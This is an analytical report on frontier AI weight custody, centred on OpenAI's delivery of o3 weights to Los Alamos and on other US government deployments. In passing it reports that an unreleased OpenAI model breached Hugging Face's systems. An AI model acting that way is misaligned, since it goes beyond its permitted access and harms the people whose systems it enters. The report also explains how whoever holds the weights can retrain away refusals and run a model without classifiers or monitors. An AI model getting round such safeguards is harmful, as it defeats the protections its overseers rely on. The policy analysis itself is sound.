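# Do government deliveries of frontier AI weights erode the norm against giving them to customers?

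## What does handing over model weights mean, and is there a norm against it?

Model weights are the numbers that a neural network learns during training. A large language model consists almost entirely of these weights, which are stored in files. A comparatively short program combines them with a user's text to produce a reply. Anyone who can read the files can run the model and alter it.

The companies that train frontier models, those at or near the highest capability available at the time, have mostly kept the weights (the model files) of their best ones to themselves. Customers send questions to servers run by the developer or a cloud company, and get answers back. In 2025, however, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, carried the weights of its o3 model to Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, where they now run on a classified supercomputer. If the US government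 can have a copy, an allied government or a large bank may ask why it cannot. The strength of their case depends on what developers had refused until then, and on whether they refused on principle or out of commercial habit.

### What the holder of a copy gets

RAND, an American research organisation, explained in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) why it focused on protecting the weights. They are the product of expensive training. By the estimates RAND collected, training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who obtains the finished weights avoids that expense but still needs computing power and the model's architecture, the plan of how the weights fit together. RAND put the cost of computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or word fragments, which is about 750 words. The architecture is hard to keep secret because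 many engineers have to know it, any of them could leave with it memorised, and an outsider may be able to work it out from the weights.

On these figures, GPT-4's training bill would have paid for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. The models are old now, but a copy of a model is worth so much because running one costs far less than making one. Running a model whose files fill terabytes takes a rack of specialised chips, which a ministry, a bank or a well-funded criminal group can afford but a hobbyist can't.

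The holder also gets the model without most of its safety stack, the filters, monitors and refusal training that a developer runs in and around it, because much of that stack sits outside the weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes such safeguards for its model Claude Opus 4. The main barrier against help with biological weapons is a set of classifiers, separate language models that read the model's inputs and outputs and block a narrow band of dangerous material. Slower monitors review past traffic. When someone finds a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets round the safeguards, Anthropic aims to strengthen the classifiers within days to weeks.

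A bare weight file includes none of this. It does include the refusal training, but the holder can train that away. In a footnote to version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's safety rulebook as of May 2025, Anthropic acknowledged that its tests against misuse might be "difficult or impossible" to pass once it released weights, because further training removes safeguards so easily. The footnote is about untrusted users. A vetted laboratory is a different case, but it could remove the safeguards just as easily.

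A developer also can't be sure of getting the weights back. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so nothing goes missing as it would if someone took plutonium from a store. A customer can hand over the disks, sign a certificate of deletion and let the developer's engineers inspect the machines, but there could still be another copy in another building. Encryption helps only partly, because a chip has to decrypt the weights before it can compute with them.

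RAND, citing news reports about Meta and Mistral, counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Both leaks followed a limited handover. Meta had sent its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for it, and within about a week the files were circulating on public file-sharing networks. Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. A leaked copy loses commercial value as better models come out, but it keeps whatever dangerous abilities it had. Anthropic's 2025 policy included deleting the weights as a last resort for a model it could not secure, but a developer can delete only the copies on machines it can reach.

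### Four forms of supply

"Access to a model" can mean at least four arrangements, and the weights are in different hands in each.

The simplest arrangement is the developer's own service. The size of the weight files makes them harder to steal, and Anthropic has begun to limit the rate at which data can leave the systems that hold them. A terabyte takes about 22 hours to transfer at 100 megabits per second and about three months at one megabit, which is long enough for someone to notice. An employee who needs the weights must also give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. But the service is only loosely the developer's own, because developers rent much of their computing, and Anthropic counts attacks on cloud providers among the threats to its weights.

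Alternatively, a cloud company hosts a copy and sells access to it alongside its other services, as Amazon and Google do with Claude and Microsoft does with OpenAI's models. The customer notices little difference because it still uses a hosted copy and doesn't hold the files, but the developer now depends on another company's staff and controls. Anthropic requires such partners to have security equivalent to its own, including multi-factor authentication, multi-party code review, insider-threat protections and penetration testing. It keeps its classifiers consistent across environments. Monitoring of past traffic and quick fixes for jailbreaks also extend to partners' systems, but with "some technical implementation differences" that Anthropic does not specify.

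A sealed appliance runs the model in the customer's building, on hardware that prevents the customer from reading the weights. Google has offered its Gemini models on customers' premises in roughly this form since 2025. If the protection works, the customer can unplug the machine but cannot make a usable copy of the weights. This arrangement is possible because, as RAND observed, most uses of a model do not require free read access to all the weights.

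Under plain delivery, the developer hands over the files, and the customer stores and runs them on machines it controls. The customer becomes a custodian, an organisation that keeps a copy on its own premises or systems. If those machines are air-gapped, meaning cut off from all outside networks, including the internet, the developer cannot send fixes remotely or watch for misuse, and must rely on what the custodian chooses to report.

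The usual division of powers looks like this, though a contract can shift some of the entries:

| Form of supply | Who can read the weights | Who can update the model | Who sees how people use it | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own servers | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Copy at a cloud company | The developer; also the cloud company's most privileged staff, unless technical controls stop them | The developer, through the cloud company | The cloud company; the developer as far as contract and set-up allow | Either company |
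| Sealed appliance | Nobody on site, if the seal holds | The developer or vendor, when the customer lets an update in | The customer; the developer only if the machine sends reports | The customer; the developer only if the machine needs a key or licence that expires |
| Plain delivery | The customer | The customer, which can install new versions or retrain the model itself | The customer | The customer |

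### A practice more than a rule

Anthropic's current published safety policy has no rule against giving customers the weights, and OpenAI's says the company might release weights after a review. Since one would expect such a rule to appear in these policies, withholding weights is more accurately called a practice than a rule. The evidence for the practice is that these companies sell access to hosted copies of their models, by subscription or by the token. This is equally consistent with a concern for safety and with the interests of a business that charges for use and does not want its product copied. A practice can still work as a norm if people expect it and a company that departs from it has to explain itself.

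The practice also covers less than the word "norm" suggests. In August 2025, OpenAI published two open-weight models, which anyone may download, and Google has a family of them called Gemma. The models these companies hold back are their best closed ones. Meta, Mistral and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba never followed the practice for their open-weight models. Custody is not an issue for those models because, as RAND put it, once a model is public there is no longer any value in securing particular copies.

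Of the leading closed developers, Anthropic wrote down something close to a condition on copies held outside the company. Version 2.2 of its policy had a clause headed "Third-party environments" in both the deployment and security standards of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the company's name for a set of safeguards for dangerous models. The clause required Anthropic to document how a model would meet all the other criteria even in a partner's environment with different safeguards.

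The requirements for a plain delivery would have been demanding. Anthropic would have had to show that the customer's site could resist criminal groups, terrorists and corporate spies (though not states that target the company specifically), and that someone there would watch for misuse and fix jailbreaks promptly. But another criterion allowed Anthropic to give trusted users a version with reduced safeguards, provided that vetting, access controls, logs and similar measures gave equivalent assurance.

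Anthropic has since removed the clause. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 8 July, contains nothing specific on copies that third parties hold. The company had rewritten the policy in February and dropped detailed lists of controls for future models, which it had found too rigid. Some of the old condition may still apply indirectly, because Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve on its ASL-3 protections, and its 2025 report on those protections includes the demands on partners. However, the promise is qualified with the words "Specifics may change".

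The Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member who reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy and settles questions of interpretation, would probably decide. An outsider could not predict the decision from the policy's text and might not learn of it, because Anthropic may omit from its public risk reports anything that national security restrictions or contracts require it to withhold. It must still disclose that it has redacted something.

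OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 treats "releasing weights" as a procedural matter, listing it with fine-tuning as an example of a change that can prompt a new safety review of an existing model. The change must be large enough that earlier reports on the model's capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably apply. Whether giving files to one laboratory counts as "releasing" them is debatable. When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group decides.

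OpenAI would then have to argue that a malicious user could not do severe harm, and the framework offers several kinds of claim for this. One is that monitors will catch such a user in time, which is hard to maintain for an air-gapped copy unless the custodian does the monitoring. Another is "trust-based access", the claim that the people who get the model will not use it in the dangerous way. That claim suits a US government laboratory very well, but it also suits an allied defence ministry and perhaps a large bank, so a delivery that rests on it gives OpenAI little ground for refusing the next trustworthy customer. The advisory group only makes recommendations; OpenAI's leadership decides, and the board may reverse the decision.

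OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document from May 2026, to meet Californian and European law. It covers encryption, continuous monitoring and multi-party approval under a heading about protecting "unreleased model weights". The word "unreleased" may or may not include a model that OpenAI sells as a service but has never published.

The Preparedness Framework's wording on weights may change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the framework's rewrite in August 2026, after one of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Two weeks later, OpenAI was still assessing a new model under the framework, and its *Path to Astra* linked to the 2025 version.

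Developers have been more exact about how strongly weights should be protected, using a scale from RAND. Each of its five security levels is defined by the kind of attacker the defences can probably stop. SL1 should stop amateurs; SL2 should stop most professionals who make a moderate effort or attack without a particular target; and SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders. SL4 should stop most standard operations by the states with the strongest cyber forces, and SL5 most of those states' top-priority operations. RAND developed these classes of attacker with experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and treats them as points on a continuum.

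Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 for models that could stand in for the scarce experts who know how to design new biological or chemical weapons, but it does not promise to meet that standard unilaterally. Google DeepMind also attached RAND levels to dangerous capabilities in the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework. These levels measure how well a holder guards a copy of the weights and don't specify who may have one. A classified government site could in principle reach a higher level than the developer does.

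Loose wording is common in these documents. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the policies of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The commitments were often too vague for an outsider to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it had kept its word. The scores measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do, so a missing clause on custody is weak evidence that a company would hand over a copy of its weights. But the omission does reduce the risk of a fine for doing so. As Stelling and colleagues note, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, and that penalty can't apply to a custody commitment the framework doesn't contain.

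### Three versions of the norm

If the norm is that no copy of the weights may exist outside the developer's own systems, cloud hosting was breaking it well before the delivery to Los Alamos and still does. Anthropic wrote its clause on third-party environments because a partner's safeguards may differ from its own, which weakens the argument that a cloud contract merely extends the developer's systems into another company's buildings.

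A looser version of the norm is "no copy under a customer's control". Cloud hosting mostly complies, because the cloud company is a supplier and the customer never has access to the files. The distinction is less clear when one firm is both supplier and customer, as with Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models and has also built them into its own Copilot products. A sealed appliance is much harder to reconcile with this version, because the customer controls the building, the power and the network connection, even if it cannot open the files. A developer can cut off a hosted copy just by closing an account, but cutting off an appliance requires a mechanism inside the machine that still works when the customer does not want it to.

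The loosest version is "no copy that a customer can read". Cloud hosting and working appliances comply with it, but plain delivery breaks it. Most of the safety reasons for guarding weights support this version, because a customer must be able to read the weights to retrain the model to stop refusing, run it without filters or pass on a usable copy. It is also the easiest version to defend when a customer asks for what Los Alamos received, because the developer can offer an appliance instead of refusing outright. The copy of o3 runs on a government machine, so it departs at least from "no copy under a customer's control". Whether it also departs from "no copy that a customer can read" depends on how OpenAI and the laboratory set up the installation.

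## What has the US government received so far, and in what form?

Public information is enough to conclude that the weights of OpenAI's o3 are on a computer run by Los Alamos, a nuclear laboratory. OpenAI and the laboratory have explained why they put the model there, but they have published very little about how they did it. For most other government deployments, including those on classified networks, the evidence either suggests that a cloud company holds the weights or does not show who holds them.

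### How o3 reached Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced a partnership with OpenAI on 30 January 2025. The lab planned to install OpenAI's latest o-series models, which reason through a problem before answering, on Venado, the lab's newest supercomputer. It also planned to move Venado to a classified network and share it with researchers from Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the other two US nuclear weapons laboratories.

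OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), published the same day, added that the company would work with Microsoft and install "o1 or another o-series model". OpenAI promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" in nuclear security, and safety consultations from its researchers with security clearances. The two organisations had already worked together to assess whether advanced models could help someone make a biological weapon.

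In May 2025, an OpenAI representative accompanied by armed security brought the o3 weights to the laboratory in locked metal briefcases, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (April 2026). The laboratory's computers have no connection to the wider internet, so OpenAI could not have sent the files to Venado online.

Vox is the only source for the briefcases. Its reporter visited in January 2026, eight months after the event, and neither the laboratory nor OpenAI mentioned them in its announcements. The installation is much better documented. At a December 2025 event, which OpenAI published as *Using AI to Fast-Track Scientific Breakthroughs* (2025), its head of science, Kevin Weil, said that OpenAI had "installed one of our frontier models" on Venado, which he described as a classified supercomputer "that the National Labs operate".

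Accounts differ on when Venado joined the classified network. Vox reported that it moved in August 2025, after first serving a wide range of research. But Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado’s Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025), dated 8 May, described the move as already under way. On 28 August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado had moved "earlier this year" and was now running o3. The move may have taken months, or Vox may have mistaken the announcement date for the date of the move.

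The difference in dates affects how secure the weights may have been. If Vox's dates are right, the weights could have spent about three months on a machine used for general science, probably with more users and looser rules than a classified one. They could have gone onto the classified network almost immediately if the laboratory's dates are right.

Sources differ slightly on the model's name. The laboratory named o3, but its parent agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration, referred only to "o-series" models in an otherwise nearly identical text, *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models* (2025). Vox also named o3, so there is little reason to doubt it.

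On the public evidence, OpenAI let Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia use the model but placed a copy only at Los Alamos. Los Alamos describes Venado as a "shared resource", which suggests that scientists at the other two laboratories use the model on that machine. Neither OpenAI nor Los Alamos has mentioned a separate set of files for Livermore or Sandia.

### What is not public about the copy

A company called Triad National Security manages Los Alamos for the National Nuclear Security Administration, so the people who look after the weights mostly work for a contractor rather than the government. If OpenAI described the delivery as an exception for government bodies, the exception would have to include private companies that run government sites.

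Neither OpenAI nor the laboratory has disclosed whether the laboratory's staff can read the weights, but they probably can. OpenAI brought the files to the site, and they run on a machine that the laboratory operates and keeps off the internet. The administrators of such a machine can normally open any file stored on it. OpenAI could have encrypted the weights and kept the key from the laboratory, but neither party has mentioned such protection.

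The two parties also have not disclosed who decides when to update the model, or whether OpenAI's cleared staff do it. On an air-gapped machine, someone has to bring in each new version physically or through a controlled transfer. The January announcement referred to "models" in the plural, so the laboratory may have expected to receive more than one.

By December 2025, OpenAI had followed o3 with GPT-5, 5.1 and 5.2. At the event that month, Weil told Brian Spears, who directs AI work at Livermore, that Spears had access to all of OpenAI's models, and then spoke separately of the model on Venado. This suggests that the government gets the newest models for ordinary work, probably through hosted services, and a separate copy that may be older for classified work.

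OpenAI may since have replaced o3 on Venado. Weil did not name the model installed there. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (2026), a July article about the laboratory's next machines, does not mention any OpenAI model. The omission is weak evidence that o3 is still in place, because a laboratory can install a new model on a classified machine without a press release.

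If OpenAI did replace o3, the laboratory may have deleted the old files, archived them or kept running o3 alongside the new model. The public record doesn't show what the agreement requires or what happened to the storage media in the briefcases.

The same question will arise when Venado retires. Vox put the average life of a supercomputer at about three to five years. Venado opened in April 2024, so it would retire between 2027 and 2029. The laboratory's July schedule puts full deployment of Venado's successors, Mission and Vision, in 2027 and 2028, later than the summer of 2026 that Vox expected. The first part of Mission, called Starlight, is due before the end of 2026. If the laboratory wants OpenAI's models on the new machines, it will have to get new copies or transfer the old ones.

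OpenAI's remaining influence over how the laboratory uses o3 is equally hard to judge. OpenAI promised to review use cases, which may mean that it can refuse them or only that it discusses them before installation, though the word "consultations" suggests an advisory role. Cleared OpenAI researchers could in principle inspect logs on site, which would give the company some view of an air-gapped copy, but OpenAI has not said that they do. The work has become more sensitive since the delivery, and the laboratory now uses Venado on the classified network to study ageing plutonium and do other weapons research.

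### Claude on classified networks

Anthropic also deployed its models on classified networks, and its chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that it was the first frontier AI company to do so. This deployment may have differed from the later Los Alamos delivery, because the government can use a model on a classified network without holding the weights. "Classified" describes the information a network may carry and who may use it, and a cloud company with the right clearances can own and staff the data centre behind it.

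That is probably how most of the Pentagon's use of Claude works. An unnamed defence official told Defense One (2026) that Claude was then the only frontier model on classified networks, partly because it was the easiest to deploy on networks powered by AWS, Amazon's cloud business. AWS supplies the largest part of the Pentagon's main cloud programme. The official did not say where the weights were.

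A firmer source is the 2026 *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in the lawsuit over the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic. The court relied on facts that neither side disputed, even though the sides had opposite interests in how much control Anthropic appeared to have. It found that the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners since March 2025. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new model before it goes into operational use.

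This is evidence of cloud hosting, but it doesn't prove that every copy was hosted that way. The court also found that Anthropic's role in putting models on Pentagon systems ends when it provides the model to the department or to a primary defence contractor. A copy that went directly to either of them could have been a delivery of the weights themselves. The judge did not need to decide whose machines held the weights, because the dispute was about whether Anthropic could interfere with a model after deployment.

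Once a model is deployed, Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut it down, or see the Pentagon's prompts. A monitoring tool gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the tool cannot block anything. Anthropic's usage policy binds the Pentagon only by contract. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a new one that completely replaces it.

So a cloud-hosted copy can leave the developer with almost as little control as delivering the weights outright would. In an ordinary commercial deployment, the developer can still make changes. When the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US public health agency, found in 2025 that the commercial version of Claude was refusing some of its prompts, Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. With Claude Gov, Anthropic would first have to hear about a problem from the Pentagon and could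 then only offer a replacement.

The important remaining difference is who can read the files. If AWS or another cloud company holds them, the Pentagon can use Claude without Anthropic watching, but it cannot retrain the model on its own or pass on a copy. This arrangement would comply with the loosest version of the norm, "no copy that a customer can read", but the one at Los Alamos probably does not.

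The public record of the Pentagon's attempt to remove Claude also reveals little about what happens to old copies of the weights. In March 2026, the Pentagon's chief information officer told all components to remove Anthropic's products from their systems within 180 days. The court's description of that order doesn't mention returning or deleting weights. If a cloud company holds them, it may be responsible for doing so.

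Amodei also claimed that Anthropic was the first frontier company to deploy at the national laboratories, but he did not say how it supplied its models. The National Nuclear Security Administration issued stop-work orders for Anthropic work when the government turned against the company. Those orders are equally consistent with hosted access and with a copy on a laboratory machine. Neither source shows that this was an earlier delivery of weights.

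### The May 2026 agreements and other deployments

After the dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon set out to avoid depending on one supplier. At a conference in Washington in May 2026, Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, described its new agreements with eight leading AI developers as a promise to let the Pentagon use their tools "for all lawful use cases" (Defense One, *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says*, 2026). Defense One did not name the companies or report where their models would run.

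The phrase about lawful uses covers what the Pentagon may do with a model, and a developer can grant that permission while the weights stay on a cloud company's servers. OpenAI's own agreement with the Pentagon, announced in February 2026, is cloud-only. The Pentagon's requests to cloud providers also suggest cloud hosting. An Oracle executive cited by Defense One said defence officials were asking these providers for systems that connect easily with one another, so that the Pentagon would not be locked in to one supplier.

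Michael stressed that putting a model on classified systems takes far more work than running software on a public cloud. That would be true whether the model ran on a private government cloud, in a sealed appliance such as the one Google offers for Gemini, or from files on the Pentagon's own machines. There is no good basis for saying that any of the eight agreements involved a plain delivery of weights, or that none did.

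Some other government arrangements sound more like possession of a model than they are. In May 2024 Sandia gave its employees a chatbot for sensitive but unclassified questions. Sandia Lab News described it as the laboratory's own instance of ChatGPT in its own "box" on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. A separate instance keeps one customer's data and traffic apart from other customers', but the model still runs on the cloud company's machines. In August 2025 Anthropic and the agency that buys for the civilian government announced an agreement to "deliver" Claude Gov to all three branches, but that wording does not show that any weights were transferred.

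Federal workers have also had access to much newer models than o3. Kelley reported in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (2026) that OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 for government work in August 2026 through ChatGPT Enterprise, its service for large organisations. The service is authorised under FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud services, so this is hosted access.

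The evidence on two other cases is thinner. In February, SiliconANGLE (2026) mentioned a reported deal for the Pentagon to use xAI's Grok with classified systems. In April, according to news reports that the court cited, the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying Mythos, a new Anthropic model with unusual skill at finding security flaws. Neither source specifies the form of supply. A spy agency might well want such a model on its own machines, which is a reason to ask whether the NSA holds the weights but not evidence that it does.

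The Los Alamos installation is therefore the only deployment here in which frontier weights clearly reached a machine run for the government. The public record through November 2026 is too patchy to rule out secret deliveries. In the table, "probably" marks a custodian inferred from the form of supply.

| Date | Model and user | Form of supply | Custodian of the weights | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
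| May 2024 | ChatGPT at Sandia, unclassified work | Hosted on Azure | Probably Microsoft | Good: Sandia Lab News is the laboratory's own publication |
| From March 2025 | Claude Gov at the Pentagon, including classified work | Partner platforms; probably hosted for the most part | Probably AWS for copies on its cloud; a contractor or the Pentagon possible for others | Strong on Anthropic's lack of control, from undisputed court findings; moderate on hosting |
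| Delivered May 2025; running by August 2025 | o3 on Venado, shared by Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia | Weights on a laboratory machine; probably plain delivery | Los Alamos, managed by Triad | Strong on the installation, from OpenAI and the laboratory; Vox alone on the briefcases; nothing public on whether staff can read the files |
| By February 2026 | Claude at the national laboratories | Not public | Not public | Weak on form: a brief company statement |
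| February 2026 | Grok for classified Pentagon systems | Not public | Not public | Weak: a passing mention of a reported deal |
| April 2026 | Mythos at the National Security Agency and NASA | Not public | Not public | Weak on form: news reports cited by the court |
| May 2026 | Models from eight developers at the Pentagon | Not public for the group | Not public | Good that agreements exist, from Michael's remarks; none on custody |
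| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 for federal agencies | Hosted through ChatGPT Enterprise | Probably OpenAI or its cloud suppliers | Good on form: Kelley names the authorised service |

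## What does a government gain from running the model in its own facilities?

The Pentagon has probably done most of its classified work with Claude on copies hosted by a cloud company, so the case for delivering the weights depends on what a government gains from having its own copy. Much of the benefit comes from putting a model inside a classified network, which a cloud company can do. Holding the files mainly lets a government retrain the model without anyone's help and be sure that nobody can take it away.

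### Data that cannot leave the network

The United States conducted more than 1,000 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992, and Los Alamos uses the records to check that the weapons still work without detonating one. Vox reported that some of the laboratory's nuclear data is so sensitive that it keeps the data on tapes in a robotic library instead of an accessible network. Staff could not enter such data into a commercial chatbot, so the laboratory has to run the model in its own facilities to use it on that data.

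A hosted copy can often do that too. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026), an analysis of the AI industry, reports that Amazon was already deploying Claude in its Secret and Top Secret cloud regions by November 2024. If the government approves that cloud for classified documents, a copy there can work on them just as well as a copy on Venado. Nuclear weapons data may be an exception, because officials may not want it in any company's data centre. The model would then have to run on the laboratory's premises, but a sealed appliance might be enough.

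Many tasks only require the model to read documents, which leaves the weights unchanged. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) described one such system, a chatbot called Terrier, in its magazine *National Security Science*. When a weapons researcher asks a question, Terrier searches more than two million documents on the classified network and bases its response on what it finds, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The laboratory's staff don't need access to the weights for this, so a hosted copy on the same network could work.

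Retraining a model on secret data is a stronger reason to hold the weights. A cloud company can retrain a model for a customer without handing over the weights, but the developer has to permit it and the cloud company has to handle the data. Under plain delivery, the laboratory can retrain the model without getting the developer's permission or giving a cloud company the data. The retrained weights might also reveal some of the secret data, in which case the laboratory could not safely return them to the developer.

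There is no public evidence that Los Alamos National Laboratory has retrained o3. Its fact sheet *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science* (2026) lists building "frontier-class AI models" from its weapons-testing data among the things that sustained investment would allow. That suggests the laboratory had not yet built such models by August 2026, and the models it has in mind may not be OpenAI's.

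A laboratory may also want the model on the computer that runs its simulations. Venado simulates how a weapon would respond to damage or stress, and a model there could in principle set up a simulation, read the result and try another. A cloud copy could do the same if the government connected the two networks, but the connection would need security approval and might be slow for large files. Earl Lawrence, chief scientist of the laboratory's National Security AI Office, told Vox that he was excited about AI someday interacting with experimental facilities as well.

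### Work that must continue when a link fails

Unlike a hosted copy, a model running on site keeps working when the customer loses its connection to the data centre. This could matter a great deal to a ship or a military base whose communications an enemy is jamming. The customer doesn't need readable weights to get this benefit. A sealed appliance on site would work equally well, provided it didn't need a new key from the vendor before the connection was restored.

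Keeping access to the model when an outside link fails is a small benefit at Los Alamos. Scientists at Livermore, near San Francisco, and at Sandia, in Albuquerque, share the copy on Venado remotely, so a broken link would still cut them off. Research on ageing plutonium can also usually wait for a repair. Military units in the field have a stronger reason to run a model locally, but they would struggle to carry and power the rack of specialised chips that a large frontier model needs. A smaller open-weight model may suit them better.

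### Keeping questions secret from the vendor

A weapons designer's questions can reveal which part of a design is causing trouble. If the model runs on an air-gapped machine that the government controls, the developer does not see the questions unless someone passes them on.

But the government can hide its prompts from the developer without taking the weights. Anthropic, for instance, cannot see the Pentagon's prompts to Claude Gov. A cloud company's cleared staff may see some traffic, depending on the technical controls. The government already trusts such companies with classified documents, so hiding the prompts from them too is a modest gain.

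Los Alamos may tell OpenAI more than the Pentagon tells Anthropic. OpenAI has promised to review nuclear uses, so someone has to explain those uses to the company. OpenAI also said, in describing its work with the Department of Energy, that researchers test models on problems in their fields and give structured feedback for developing future systems. That feedback need not include classified prompts, but the relationship does not depend on keeping OpenAI uninformed.

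### Protection against a vendor that withdraws

A developer could go bankrupt, change its usage policy or fall out with the government, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon. Grogan argues that the government's main worry is the vendor's discretion. Even if the vendor's current policy is acceptable, a government that has built military systems on the vendor's model is at risk as long as the vendor can change or stop the service. After plain delivery, the vendor can no longer change or stop the copy the government already has.

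A hosted copy can also remove much of it, as with Claude Gov, which Anthropic cannot shut down. The cloud company still can, but a contract can limit its right to do so. Grogan also reports that the US government was drafting procurement rules that would require AI vendors to grant irrevocable rights to any lawful use. Such a right is weaker than possession because the government might have to enforce it in court during a crisis, but the developer would not have to hand over files.

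Neither a delivered copy nor a hosted service guarantees access to the next model. If OpenAI had ended the partnership right after the delivery, Los Alamos could have kept running o3 for as long as it had suitable hardware, but it would have fallen further behind with each new release. A delivered copy therefore lets a government keep using the model while it looks for another supplier.

A vendor can also withhold help by training its model to refuse certain requests. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported that the Pentagon had sought "minimal refusal rates" from OpenAI. The Intercept, the news site that published the story, uncovered the request through a freedom of information lawsuit. A willing developer can meet such a request without delivering the weights, by training a version that refuses less and hosting it in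 a classified cloud. If the developer is unwilling, the government needs weights that it can retrain. This is the clearest case in which only plain delivery of a closed model would do, though it also gives the developer the most reason to refuse delivery.

### What Los Alamos has got from o3

Scientists use the model on Venado from their desktop computers, much as other people use ChatGPT. When Los Alamos National Laboratory announced the launch of o3, it listed work on guardrails against biological threats as well as research on ageing plutonium. Researchers at the laboratory told Vox that they increasingly use AI to come up with hypotheses, such as new compounds or materials to test. They were talking about AI in general, so it's unclear how much of this work involves o3.

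The best evidence of heavy use comes from Gary Grider, who runs high-performance computing at Los Alamos National Laboratory. He told Vox that demand was immediately overwhelming and that he was surprised "how fast people became dependent on it". In a later notice marking one year of partnership with OpenAI, Los Alamos wrote that laboratories report "increased use" of the models on Venado. Scientists don't keep using a tool they find useless, so this use is evidence of value, but it does not show how much time they saved or how often the model was wrong.

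Demand for the copy on Venado also doesn't show that its users needed the weights on site. If Vox's dates are right, some of the early demand may have come from unclassified work, for which a hosted model would have been enough. Demand for classified work may reflect a shortage of good chatbots cleared for it, which a classified cloud could also relieve. Nobody appears to have isolated the benefit of delivery by publishing a comparison of the Venado copy with a similar hosted model on the same classified tasks.

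In the August announcement, Los Alamos National Laboratory counted "hundreds of applications" of OpenAI's models across the national laboratories, not just on Venado. OpenAI reported that 1,500 scientists at nine laboratories tried its advanced models on 28 February 2025, more than two months before the weights reached Los Alamos. The trial shows how much interest there was in the models, and that a large trial could go ahead without delivering the weights.

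According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, one of its participants in the trial said that reliability "remains a concern" but was improving. Another, the mathematician Russell Bent, asked a model for help modelling natural gas pipelines and compared the results with other implementations. Repeating such comparisons on many problems with the delivered model would be a good way to measure its benefit.

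Venado's best-documented scientific successes have a different origin. The August announcement praised breakthroughs in materials science, disease treatment and the energy grid from the machine's first year, most of which came before o3 arrived. Los Alamos National Laboratory explained that the materials researchers used specialised models, which predict the energy and forces of atoms from their positions, to simulate many different materials atom by atom. These results are a good argument for buying supercomputers with AI chips, but they don't show how valuable a language model's weights are.

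Los Alamos National Laboratory ran an experiment with human participants using language models supplied by OpenAI. It reported in June 2025 that AI could help novices carry out complex biological work, in this case using *E. coli* to make and purify insulin. The study was about risk, since the same help could serve someone with malicious aims. It did not test whether the copy on Venado helps weapons scientists.

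Terrier, which indexes documents at Los Alamos National Laboratory, comes closest to a practical result in classified work. Its manager, Tiffany Clendenin, estimated that one person would need about 2,000 years to catalogue and index the laboratory's eight decades of documents. Earlier software often misread documents when converting scans into text, which produced a poor index. Language models now summarise the documents and pick out keywords, which weapons experts can review. The laboratory gave no figure for the automated index's accuracy and did not name the language models. If they are open-weight models, Terrier is evidence that the laboratory can do valuable classified work without a delivery from OpenAI.

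The rest is mostly prediction and praise. At the August launch, Kevin Weil of OpenAI said that work which once took years "could happen in months", and an Nvidia executive called Venado a "frontier AI factory". Both companies had products in the machine. Bob Webster, the laboratory's deputy director of weapons, told Vox that "we're doing calculations I could only dream of doing" in the 1980s, but he meant computing in general. Some good results may be classified, so the lack of published ones is only weak evidence against the model, but without them outsiders cannot check how large the benefit is.

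Running the model in-house also has drawbacks. Venado's move to the classified network cut off several open research projects, which Vox reports is a big reason for building its successors, Mission and Vision. The Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026) names Hewlett Packard Enterprise as the builder of both, using Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. Supercomputers can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and a chip cannot run a weapons simulation while it is answering a chatbot's users. A cloud customer also pays for computing but can usually rent more without waiting years for a new machine.

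### What open-weight models offer instead

An agency can get all four benefits from an open-weight model without any developer's agreement. When OpenAI took o3 to Los Alamos, its most recent open-weight model was GPT-2. In August 2025 it released two more, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute them. An agency can copy these models onto an air-gapped machine and retrain them on classified data without telling OpenAI.

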